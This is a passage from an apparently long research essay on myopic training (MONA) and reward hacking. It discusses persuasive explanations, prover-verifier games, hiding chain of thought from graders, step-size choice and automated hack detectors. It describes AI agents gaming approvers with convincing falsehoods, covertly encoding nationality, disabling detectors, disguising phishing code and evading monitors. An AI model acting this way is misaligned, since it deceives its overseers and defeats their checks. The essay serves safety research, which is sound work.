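An approver who can't see the point of an action could ask the agent to explain it. Farquhar and colleagues allow this in MONA, as long as the explanation comes before the approver scores the action. The explanation belongs to the same step as the action, so it doesn't bring later rewards back into the objective. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that asking for explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

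The notation shows why. If the agent submits an explanation x with its action a, then

A(s,a,x) = V(s,a) + e(s,a,x)

The explanation changes what the approver thinks of the action but not what the action is worth, so x appears only in the error. (When a chatbot answers a question, the reasons are part of the product and have some value of their own, which this leaves out.)

An honest explanation helps when the approver would otherwise underrate an action. Suppose an unfamiliar action is worth 0.9, but the approver doesn't see the point of it and gives it 0.4. A familiar action is worth 0.6 and gets 0.6, so training favours it and loses 0.3 in value. If the agent can explain the unfamiliar action, the approver raises that action's score to 0.9 and training favours it instead. The AlphaGo move that looked like a blunder might have won approval this way.

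However, training doesn't stop when the error reaches zero. For any given action, the explanation with the largest e gets the highest score. A bad action worth 0.2 will beat both of the others if the agent finds an explanation that raises its score to 0.95.

### Low scores for what the approver can't understand

In an online discussion of informed oversight, Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, asked Paul Christiano why the approver couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale they didn't understand. This would limit the agent to the approver's level, but Dai thought that was acceptable because developers could amplify the agent later, for instance by having many copies work together. If that didn't work, the agent could explain its action to give the approver a hint.

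Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an approver who insists on understanding those reasons will never approve them. Amplification might reveal the reasons only once the agent had become much more capable, and by then it would be finding new actions that the approver couldn't follow. An agent restricted like this would lose out to agents that other developers trained without the restriction.

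He also saw two problems with hints. The approver sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, which could mean bringing in a critic to argue against the agent. A hint also may not be enough to expose what an agent knows from complicated regularities in its training data.

Dai then asked why the approver needed the reason at all, since the agent could point out that the action had worked before and invite the approver to look. Christiano replied that the agent might know something the approver didn't, including why the action only looked good. His example was an AI that guards against attacks and gets a high reward when it looks as if no attack happened. It can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have detected them, and the record looks the same either way.

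Christiano held that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. Dai doubted that this distinguished people from agents. A person with an imperfect attack detector might try several defences, find one that happens to fool the detector, and keep using it because no attacks show up. Dai is right that people can make this mistake without an AI's help, but training tries a great many actions, which makes it much like the powerful search that Christiano named as an exception.

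Dai's rule would limit what an agent can do through plans that nobody understands. It does much less against one-step gaming, because the actions that game an approver are often easy to understand. The painkiller answer came with a simple, plausible reason. Giving a low score to anything confusing would penalize a correct answer whose explanation is difficult, but not the wrong one.

Another participant described an agent that has a harmful goal, searches for plans that serve it and look good "with some normal explanation", and then submits the plan and the explanation together. Someone replied that further training should favour a similar agent that cared less about the harmful goal and more about looking good. That might remove the goal, though reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee it. Even then, an agent that cares only about looking good still has an incentive to game its approver.

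### How explanations affect people's judgement

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether explanations help people judge claims they know little about. They divided 80 people into five groups and gave each person 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, aiming to make them hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups each saw the claims with one addition: ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by GPT-3.5 based on those paragraphs, both the paragraphs and the explanation, or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

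The single explanation's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table divides the claims by whether that verdict was right, including for the groups that never saw the explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
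| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, the explanation raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74%. The paragraphs raised it to 73%, but reading them took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Showing them the paragraphs as well didn't significantly improve their accuracy on these claims, even though they spent as long on each claim as people who saw only the paragraphs.

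On these figures, if explanations are right a share p of the time, they beat the paragraphs when

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 70%. With 16 people in each group, this is only a rough estimate. The calculation also assumes that wrong explanations stay as persuasive as they were in the study, where the researchers had simply asked a model to explain its verdict.

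Training on approval would probably make the agent's justifications more persuasive. People who reached the right verdict despite a wrong explanation most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself (41% of cases). Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent, which would remove that clue.

A model that argues freely can also mislead people who talk with it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. They found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the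 case against it, so training on those ratings would have rewarded that side. However, debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Because the researchers chose which side the model argued, the experiment is evidence about how readers respond to free argument, not about what an agent would learn to write.

AI judges have a similar weakness. Researchers reported in January 2026 that altering an agent's reasoning can sharply raise the rate at which these judges give false approvals.

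### Training an agent to be checkable

Developers can also train the agent to write explanations that a less capable checker can verify. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers did this with grade-school mathematics. A prover model wrote solutions, and a verifier model, trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, scored how convincing each solution was.

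The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included the latest solutions from both roles, so tricks that had worked in one round were less likely to work in the next.

Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. In the helpful role, the reward was

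- v, if the solution was correct and v was positive
- −v, if the solution was wrong and v was positive
- −1, if v was zero or negative

The helpful prover was therefore penalized more for a wrong solution when the solution was more convincing, whereas training on approval alone would have rewarded the prover more. The researchers could reverse the incentive because they knew the right answer to every problem.

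OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also tested whether people could check the solutions, giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. The researchers also trained a prover only for correct answers, with no verifier. Its accuracy rose a great deal, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones.

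The helpful prover's solutions stayed about as easy to judge as they were before training, but its accuracy rose only half as much as that of the prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other, a gap known as the legibility tax.

In another version of the experiment, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, a direct case of one-step approval gaming. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, then trained a new verifier on its right and wrong solutions. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, and some withstood 8,000 training steps. But in a pilot study, people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. The researchers say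 the pilot had design flaws, so this is weak evidence that a robust verifier alone won't make solutions legible to people.

A second flawed pilot suggested that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge as the rounds went on. If so, a small verifier is a useful stand-in for a human approver, but training against it also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. Training became unstable and the provers were weak when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier with as much compute as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

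Kim and Lee suspected that the legibility tax arose partly because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They therefore trained one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the final answer. The solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. This removed the tax in their setting, but they used a seven-billion-parameter model and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that their version of the original game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered the 22.3% score.

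The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and on those problems a faithful translator would have to argue for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee's reward discourages this by penalizing convincing translations of wrong answers during training. Like Kirchner and colleagues, they need to know the right answers.

The main limitation of prover-verifier training as a remedy for approval gaming is that it needs problems with known answers, while developers rely on approval mostly where they have no answer key. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that legibility learned on problems with known answers might carry over to others, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this. A legible solution also doesn't have to reflect how the agent arrived at it. This doesn't matter in arithmetic, where each step is right or wrong regardless of how the agent found it, but an approver who checks every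 sentence of a plagiarized analysis still won't learn that the agent copied it.

### Keeping the reasoning out of the score

Many models now write a chain of thought, which is working text produced before they act or answer. Developers can keep this text for audit while hiding it from the grader that determines the reward, as OpenAI aims to do during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) explains that if the reward evaluates the chain of thought, the model may learn to write misleading reasoning. The company wants to preserve what it calls monitorability. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model as more monitorable if it states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat than if it leaves this out.

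The separation can fail by accident, as it did when AI graders saw the chain of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this exposure hadn't damaged monitorability.

Some evidence suggests that models find it hard to alter their reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that gave more than 13 models instructions about their chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most models were below 10%. The same models followed instructions about their final answer in 38% to 69% of cases. Reinforcement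 learning on tasks with verifiable answers reduced control over the chain of thought more than tenfold.

This is a reason to trust unscored reasoning more than an explanation written for the approver, but it doesn't show that scoring the reasoning would be safe. The study tested whether a model could follow an instruction, whereas a reward can reshape the reasoning over thousands of updates without the model trying to hide anything.

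An audit also comes too late to correct the score. If the chain of thought behind the painkiller answer showed that the chatbot was guessing, an auditor might notice, but the rater would already have given the answer a nine. Developers could penalize answers whose reasoning looks bad in the audit, but then the reasoning would affect the reward again.

### Four designs for one question

The painkiller question shows how these designs differ in practice.

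| Design | What the rater sees | What can still earn a wrong answer a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | The name of the drug | The rater's existing beliefs about the drugs |
| Action with checkable claims | The name and a cited entry in a drug reference | An entry that the rater doesn't open, or one that is true but leaves out the danger |
| Action with free argument | The name and the chatbot's reasons | Any reasons that persuade the rater |
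| Reasoning kept for audit | The name, while an auditor can read the reasoning | The rater's existing beliefs, unless the auditor catches the error |

Hiding the explanation prevents it from persuading the rater, but doesn't teach the rater any pharmacology. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, Wikipedia paragraphs were the nearest thing to checkable claims. People took longer to use them than a free-form explanation, but judged more accurately the claims that the explanation got wrong.

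Letting the agent argue freely is most useful when the approver knows enough to test the argument, as an engineer might with a colleague's design, and when nobody is training the agent on the resulting scores. In the painkiller question, the approver doesn't know enough to test the argument, and the agent is being trained on the scores.

A developer could combine checkable claims with reasoning kept for audit. Raters would score the answer and the claims they have checked, give no credit for unchecked claims, and leave the chain of thought to auditors. The chatbot would then gain little from a persuasive but unsupported reason. But the raters would underrate good answers whose support takes too long to check, a milder form of the loss Christiano expected from Dai's rule.

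## How much strategy fits inside one approved step

How much an approver has to check depends partly on how long the agent works before it gets a score, and developers choose that length. They can score a chatbot's answer token by token or as a whole. For an agent that uses a computer, they can score each tool call, such as a web search or a typed command, or wait until it has worked for an hour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that most environments have a natural step size, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a website, but developers don't have to use it.

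The researchers define a step as ending when the environment responds, so an hour of work contains many steps. But if the agent gets one approval at the end of the hour, and training credits that approval to everything the agent did, the hour is effectively one long step. The researchers did something similar in an auction experiment left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other, and in the myopic version each learned from one auction at a time, however many rounds of bidding it took.

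The choice of step length can turn a multi-step hack into a single-step one. In the programming experiment, myopic training gave the agent no reason to write easy tests, because the reward for the code didn't count toward the tests. If a developer merged the test and code turns into one step with a single score, writing easy tests and shallow code would become one high-scoring action, which myopic training would reinforce.

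### Planning before the score arrives

Myopia applies only between steps. Within a step, all tokens receive the same score, so training rewards an early passage that helps a later one raise that score. A research agent could define a term loosely on the first page of a report and rely on that definition for an unsupported conclusion on the last page, and one approval would cover both.

Hidden reasoning allows more planning without lengthening the visible action. Before it names a painkiller, a chatbot can draft several answers, consider how each would look to the rater and submit the most convincing one. The rater sees only one line, but if that line scores well, training also reinforces the reasoning behind it. Lindner told Filan that developers often reward reasoning models only at the end, so strange text in the chain of thought might become part of a hack if it helped the model reach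 a high score. He added that rewarding each piece of reasoning for looking good might remove the strange text while the model kept encoding the same information covertly.

Suppose an agent has ten options for each move. A three-move step then has 10³, or 1,000, possible sequences, and a ten-move step has 10¹⁰, or 10 billion. In either case, the agent chooses among all of these sequences to win a single approval.

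The room for gaming grows more slowly than the number of possible sequences. If the approver's errors were independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for every sequence, the approver would overrate the most overrated of 1,000 sequences by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, and the most overrated of 10 billion by about twice that. Training would also try only a tiny share of the 10 billion.

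Short steps also need more approvals, and each one is another chance to fool the approver. A 30-move task takes ten approvals with three-move steps and three with ten-move steps. If the agent found the most overrated sequence at every step, the approver's errors would add up to about 32 standard deviations with the short steps and 19 with the long ones. On these assumptions, short steps reduce the total error only if the approver judges them much more accurately, with a typical error at least 40% smaller than on long steps.

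### What an approver misses in a short piece

An approver can often judge a shorter step better, but not always, because the value of a move may depend on what follows. Filan, who follows computer Go, said that some AI opening moves look bad until one plays out about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts around 200. An approver scoring single moves would mark these openings down, but might see why they work when scoring ten-move sequences.

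The same difficulty comes up with agents that use tools. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or harmful, then asked AI judges to do the same. Neutral steps were the hardest for the judges to label. Fan and colleagues say this is mainly because it often becomes clear only later whether such a step was useful, for instance when the agent uses or ignores what a search returned.

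They also used the judges' labels to help pick the best of eight runs on research tasks. Normally, a judge counted a step as harmful if it depended on an earlier mistake. When the judges instead labelled each step independently, the success rate of the chosen runs fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with one judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another. With a third judge, which had done worst under the original rule, the rate rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Context seems to help a judge that can follow how one mistake leads to another.

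Under MONA, an approver scoring the twentieth step can read the first nineteen but has to forecast the steps that follow. The shorter the step, the more the approver has to forecast.

### Choosing a step size

Farquhar and colleagues give two rules for the size of a step. It should be the largest unit that designers can evaluate accurately, and it should be safely smaller than the amount of work in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. The stricter rule sets the limit. They think the second rule may permit a long step for a weak agent but require a very short one for a strongly superhuman agent, and they say nobody knows how short.

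Sometimes making steps smaller doesn't help. As Fan and colleagues note, a tool call can do something irreversible, such as deleting an essential file. A single call is already the natural unit for a step, so developers would have to restrict which calls the agent can make. A single word can also be inaccurate, such as the name of the wrong painkiller, and showing less text to a rater who knows no pharmacology won't help them judge it.

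Lindner described the second rule to Filan as choosing the largest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For example, developers might stop a research agent after an hour and score its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

He recommends threat modelling to find the limit, which means working out what harm a model could do in a given time and how. He also recommends testing the approver, with whatever assistance it will have, on work of several lengths. He expects arguments to establish that steps up to some short length are safe, and experiments to suggest that longer ones are safe too. Developers would then decide how far to rely on the experiments. Filan observed that for some problems, such as sycophancy, an AI doesn't need long to corrupt its oversight. Threat modelling would help little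 there, since a chatbot can flatter someone in its first sentence.

### The loan agent's two hacks

The loan experiment offers some evidence about which hacks fit inside one step. The ordinarily trained agent began by slanting its summaries in a way that also swayed a frozen model, and only later developed a code that it could read better than that model. Farquhar and colleagues tracked the change by calculating

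learned decision advantage = (agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward

A value near zero means that an untrained reader does about as well with the summaries as the agent does. Under ordinary training, the value started low and gradually rose to about the MONA agent's level of around 50%. Farquhar and colleagues call the early version a single-step hack, because it needed little coordination between the summary and the decision.

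The measure doesn't show coordination by itself, because the MONA agent also reached about 50% by writing neutral summaries and learning to make good decisions from them. The two cases can be told apart by changing only the applicant's nationality. When the researchers did this, it affected the ordinary agent's decisions but not the MONA agent's.

Shorter steps would not have removed the first hack, since slanting a summary takes only one step. Slanting it earned the MONA agent no reward because the summary's score didn't depend on the loan decision. The easier, single-step hack appeared first in this task, as one would expect if training finds simple exploits before complicated ones, but one task is weak evidence for a general pattern.

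A hack can also cross a step boundary by accident. Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't learn to pick up unintended traces of nationality in its own summaries, since a correct decision would be rewarded immediately. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model too poor at decoding, and said that stronger optimization might still teach the agent to do this. He thought such an accident was much more likely here than in a task that required conveying more information, because nationality took only two values.

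### How accurately judges evaluate longer work

Recent tests of AI judges give some idea of how accuracy changes with run length. The best judge that Fan and colleagues tested, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it correctly identified the first harmful step, or that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The table orders their four kinds of task by run length, averaged over successful and unsuccessful runs.

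| Task | Average steps per run | Steps labelled correctly | Runs with the first error correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts | 3.6 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| Open-ended research | 6.5 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| Tool use over several turns | 10.4 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| Customer-service conversations | 14.2 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

On the longer tasks, the judge was more accurate at labelling steps but worse at finding where a run first went wrong. The two longest kinds of run contained a higher share of correct steps, and judges tended to label steps as correct, which may have raised their scores on those runs. The tasks also differed in subject, so the table can't isolate the effect of length. Still, this judge's performance didn't collapse, at least up to about 14 steps.

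Finding the step that caused an agent to fail is harder in much longer runs. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method that, on one benchmark, identified the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. Part of the drop comes from having more steps to choose from. An approver who gives one score to the whole run also has an easier task, because they only need to notice that something went wrong.

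*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to approval by asking judges which of two runs was better. The best judge was right about 70% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Judges that read both runs together declined most steeply, probably because they had twice as much text to read. Even the longest category averaged only about 6,500 tokens per run, so the results above 32,000 must come from few examples.

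Judges in this benchmark were most accurate on runs with a medium number of turns, not on the shortest ones. This may be partly because many of the short tasks tested whether an agent knew when not to use a tool, and judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls. An agent trained on such scores could learn to add useless calls.

Judges often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end of a run if the earlier turns had been helpful, which is a more serious weakness for long steps. When the whole run gets a single approval, the approver can let a harmful last action through because the early work was good. A separate approval for the last action would at least make the approver look at it.

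Detection also depends on what the judge sees. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the correct runs equally often because the text it read was the same. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. The desk followed a script and each faulty run had only one fault, so this was close to the easiest case for checking steps.

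Current agents can take many actions before anyone scores them. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) concerns agents that operate a computer, whose runs can take hundreds of steps and cover tens of subgoals. OSWorld, an existing benchmark for such agents, scores only the final state of the computer. An agent trained on that kind of score could take hundreds of actions within one approved step, far more than in the runs where Fan and colleagues' best judge still missed the first error about a third of the time.

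### Knowing that a step is small enough

None of these measurements identifies a safe length. Farquhar and colleagues don't say how accurate an approver must be for their first rule, and if the standard were finding the first error in 90% of runs, the best judge in the table would fail even on the shortest tasks. The agents in these tests also weren't being trained against the judges. Such training would push an agent towards whatever the judges overrate, so a length at which a judge looks reliable in these tests is better treated as an upper limit on the safe length.

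Camera Dropbox shows how a designer who knew the hack could set the limit. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize, which they consider closely related to step size. Longer horizons generally led to more hacking but also tended to improve performance, especially when the approval was noisy. They then used semi-transparent blocks, so that the agent needed one, two or three to obstruct the camera. When it needed more blocks, it could be trained with a longer horizon without learning the hack.

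Developers of real agents don't know how many moves the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative estimate. Even then, the limit can't rule out longer hacks, because an agent may stumble on the first part of one if that part happens to score well. Looking further ahead also doesn't always improve performance. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the second step that looks better leads to a large loss on the third.

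## Whether one-step gaming is easier to catch

Farquhar and colleagues accept that myopic training leaves one-step hacks in place, partly because they expect people to catch these more easily than multi-step hacks. They call this a pragmatic argument, and their blog post lists the ease of evaluating single actions as an assumption. Their experiments test whether myopia prevents multi-step hacks and don't measure how often people notice either kind.

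They give several reasons for the assumption. An agent has fewer strategies to choose from in one step than in ten, which Lindner described to Filan as less "attack surface". It also has no earlier step in which to weaken a later check. It is still in a situation people know, whereas a long run can take it into an unfamiliar one. Lindner thinks in unfamiliar situations, people may rely more on the numerical reward and less on their own understanding.

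Another reason is that a one-step hack leaves a single action to blame, though Farquhar and colleagues only hint at this. They warn in an appendix that future agents may misbehave without anyone being able to tell exactly what went wrong, or even that anything did.

In a footnote, the researchers hypothesize that a multi-step run is harder to judge than a single step of similar length, because the agent can react to each response from the environment and the possible paths branch. They add that very long single steps are also very hard to evaluate.

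### How well the reasons hold up

Having fewer strategies to consider helps a reviewer who can recognize the bad ones. The painkiller question has only two answers, and the rater still approved the wrong one.

The point about earlier steps is sounder. In Camera Dropbox, once the agent has blocked the camera, the camera no longer records what happens at the hole. An agent with only one step can't interfere with the evidence beforehand like this, so the evidence about its action is more likely to be intact. But the approver still has to interpret that evidence, and a persuasive reason in the same answer can affect how they interpret it.

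Familiarity helps people notice things that look odd. Lindner expects the preparations for a multi-step hack to look odd, but a false answer to an ordinary question may not. Wen and colleagues, whose models became better at convincing people of wrong answers, found in preliminary results that raters accepted more of the wrong arguments with 100% confidence after RLHF than before. If a developer had sent auditors only the answers that raters were unsure about, the auditors would not have seen these.

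Once someone knows that something is wrong, a one-step hack is easier to locate because only one action can be to blame. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a test called HackBench, in which a monitor reads the full record of an AI agent's research work, with every command numbered, and must return the numbers of the commands that carried out a hack. A one-step hack makes most of this search unnecessary, although someone may still have to find the false sentence in a long answer. But people only search if they suspect a hack, and the rater who gave the painkiller answer a nine had no reason to suspect one.

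### Crude hacks and persuasive ones

Some one-step hacks are easy to see. Hard-coded test outputs appear in the program as a list of special cases. Wen and colleagues mention an older summarization model trained to maximize ROUGE, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Its summaries were barely readable. Farquhar and colleagues have this sort of failure in mind when they say that single-step hacking is more likely to produce useless than dangerous behaviour.

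The next step can also reveal small mistakes. In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked whether an agent that earns approval for one small action at a time would learn to fool its judges. Rohin Shah replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive approver might approve a click on "Menu", but they would then see that the agent was on the wrong page and approve going back. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and he recommended showing the approver the immediate result of each click. His reply works well for lapses of attention, but the painkiller answer is different because the next thing the approver sees might be a user thanking the chatbot.

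A persuasive falsehood scores well because the approver misses the error. Training discourages the errors the approver notices, so the hacks that remain tend to be the ones the approver can't see, however short the step is. Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually discover a bad model by checking a few examples themselves, and that this may fail here because developers can be misled in the same way.

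### Auditing a thousand steps

Suppose a developer suspects that the approver is missing something and pays for a slow, careful review of randomly chosen steps. If a share h of steps contain a hack, and the reviewer spots a hack that is in front of them with probability d, the chance of catching at least one in n reviews is

1 − (1 − h·d)ⁿ

Let hacks occur in 1% of steps, and let the developer review 1,000 of them, so the sample contains about ten hacks. A reviewer who spots half of the hacks they examine has a chance of about 99% of catching at least one:

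1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

If the reviewer shares the approver's blind spot and notices only one hack in a thousand, the chance is about 1%:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.010

The better reviewer would reach that 1% after reviewing two steps. The other would need about 500,000 reviews to reach 99%. In the formula, doubling d has about the same effect as doubling n, but the two reviewers differ in d by a factor of 500, and few developers could carry out 500 times as many reviews. Choosing a reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the approver's therefore matters more than adding audits.

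The relevant d is the chance of spotting a hack that the approver has already missed. A reviewer's general accuracy can be a poor guide to this. A second rater who knows no pharmacology might catch most spelling mistakes, contradictions and rude replies but still pass the painkiller answer. A pharmacist would audit that answer far better, even if they missed some of the spelling mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's chance of catching each hack is independent of whether they caught the others. But "spots half the hacks" could mean that the reviewer has a 50% chance of being able to recognize this kind of hack at all. In that case, the reviewer would catch or miss all ten hacks in the sample together, and the audit would succeed about half the time, whether the developer reviews 1,000 steps or 100,000. Adding a second reviewer with different training would then help more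 than doubling the first reviewer's hours.

One in a thousand is an extreme figure, chosen for illustration. After RLHF, the raters in the study by Wen and colleagues still rejected 30% to 52% of the wrong answers in the three setups. An audit by such raters would almost certainly flag some hacks. But they also rejected right answers, and in one setup they were wrong more often than right overall, so a developer couldn't have learned much from a rejection without another way to check it.

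### What automated detectors recognize

Automated detectors are cheaper than pharmacists, and some of them use information that a human approver never sees. One method uses a probe of the model's internal activity. Its inventors recorded this activity for two short examples, one in which an AI answers yes when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers no, and scored new outputs along the direction of the difference between them. The method worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, but it did little better than guessing on the misleading programs in the study by Wen and colleagues.

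Wen and colleagues added a small neural network to the method and reported the best result from many settings, which favours the detector, so bad tuning is unlikely to explain the failure. A likely explanation is that the deliberately trained model had learned a distinct mode of writing bad code, while the RLHF-trained model may just have been writing the kind of code that had scored well before. If so, there was no intention to deceive for the detector to find.

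Language models that read the output do better on cruder hacks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 responses and agent runs. Among the detectors that covered every source, the four strongest correctly classified 98–100% of cases when judging whether the agent had tampered with its reward, for example by replacing a checking function with one that always passes. They correctly classified 91–95% of cases for hacks of style, such as padding, and 79–92% for evaluation gaming, which includes hard-coded answers.

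No published experiment appears to have tested the same detectors on the same kind of hack in both single-turn and multi-turn form. The closest evidence comes from Quan and colleagues, who compared two datasets of long runs with tool use to their four other sources, which consist mostly of single responses to coding and writing tasks.

| Detector | Accuracy on the other sources | Accuracy on multi-turn tool use |
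|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% |

Four of the five detectors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the long runs, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points, as Farquhar and Lindner would predict. GPT-5 Nano did better on the long runs, but it was a poor detector that raised false alarms on 35% of the clean cases overall. Quan and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, because the two groups of data also differ in subject, length, types of hack and method of labelling.

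The short tasks may also have been unusually easy to monitor. About half of the cases in the "other" group come from a dataset whose prompts state the flawed metric that the response will be scored on. A line such as "the letter will be scored partly on its number of positive words" shows the detector what to look for. Developers can't include such a line when they don't know what weakness their raters have. The test also left out sycophancy, which the benchmark covers only in multiple-choice form, and had no category for answers that are simply false but convincing. The table therefore supports the claim that long runs are harder to monitor for known kinds of hack, but it provides little evidence about the kind of one-step gaming that people miss.

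Detection also depends on how much the agent reveals. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested a monitor on several versions of each record of an agent's hack. With the agent's full reasoning, the monitor caught 82% of hacks at a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 62% when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove open mentions of hacking, and 44% when they left only the agent's actions and their results. The rewriting reduced detection most for hacks that closely resembled legitimate work.

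When hacks are rare, false alarms make these figures less useful than they look. If 1% of runs contain a hack, 1,000 runs include ten. The monitor that sees the full reasoning would catch about eight of them, and the one that sees only actions would catch about four. Each would also raise about 50 false alarms. Someone then has to tell the hacks from the false alarms, and if that person shares the approver's blind spot, they may dismiss the correct alarms.

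### From catching a hack to removing it

A developer can catch a hack without knowing what causes it. In the loan experiment, Lindner's team showed that the ordinarily trained agent was using nationality. But Lindner told Filan that they could only guess exactly how the summaries conveyed it, even though the process took two steps and the researchers had designed the task.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the two simpler monitors that missed the healthcare hacks had to describe the mechanism of any hack they reported. They examined three responses from each of 16 points in training. At least some of those 48 responses must have come from after the hacking began, so more samples of the same kind might not have helped.

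The right fix depends on why the rater approved the answer. Suppose a pharmacist catches the painkiller answer. The rater may have liked its confident tone, its plausible reason or its length. If the developer penalizes confidence but the reason was what persuaded the rater, the chatbot can learn to give the same wrong answer in a less confident tone. Correcting that one answer in the training data would fix the fact, but the rater could still be misled in the same way on other questions.

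Penalizing an agent when a detector flags it is another risky fix. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money through phishing emails until a scanner detects its malicious code. If developers then train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to disguise the code instead of giving up the attacks. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. They argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn the disguise, because disguising code doesn't make an action look more useful to the approver. This argument fails if each alarm lowers the score in the same step, because disguising the code then raises the score immediately, and myopic training will reinforce it.

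How easily an agent evades a penalty depends on what the detector reads. *hacktrace* (2026) compared detectors of shortcuts in code by using them as penalties during training. The model learned to evade a detector that relied on wording. Another, which read the model's internal activity as it wrote, led to the least cheating and still detected shortcuts in the newly trained model's output. The experiment used one eight-billion-parameter model and lasted only 120 to 360 training steps, so the model might have learned to evade that detector too with longer training. A developer who penalizes a hack this way needs a second reviewer, whose verdicts never enter the reward, to check whether the hack is gone or has only stopped triggering the first detector.

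## How influence on a human approver builds up across steps

Human approvers get tired, remember earlier answers, come to trust an agent that has done well, and change their minds about what a good answer looks like. In most of the examples so far, the approver was fixed, so an answer earned the same score at step 20 as at step 1. If θₜ stands for the approver's state of mind at step t, their score is A(s,a,θₜ), and θ₂₀ depends on what the agent did in steps 1 to 19.

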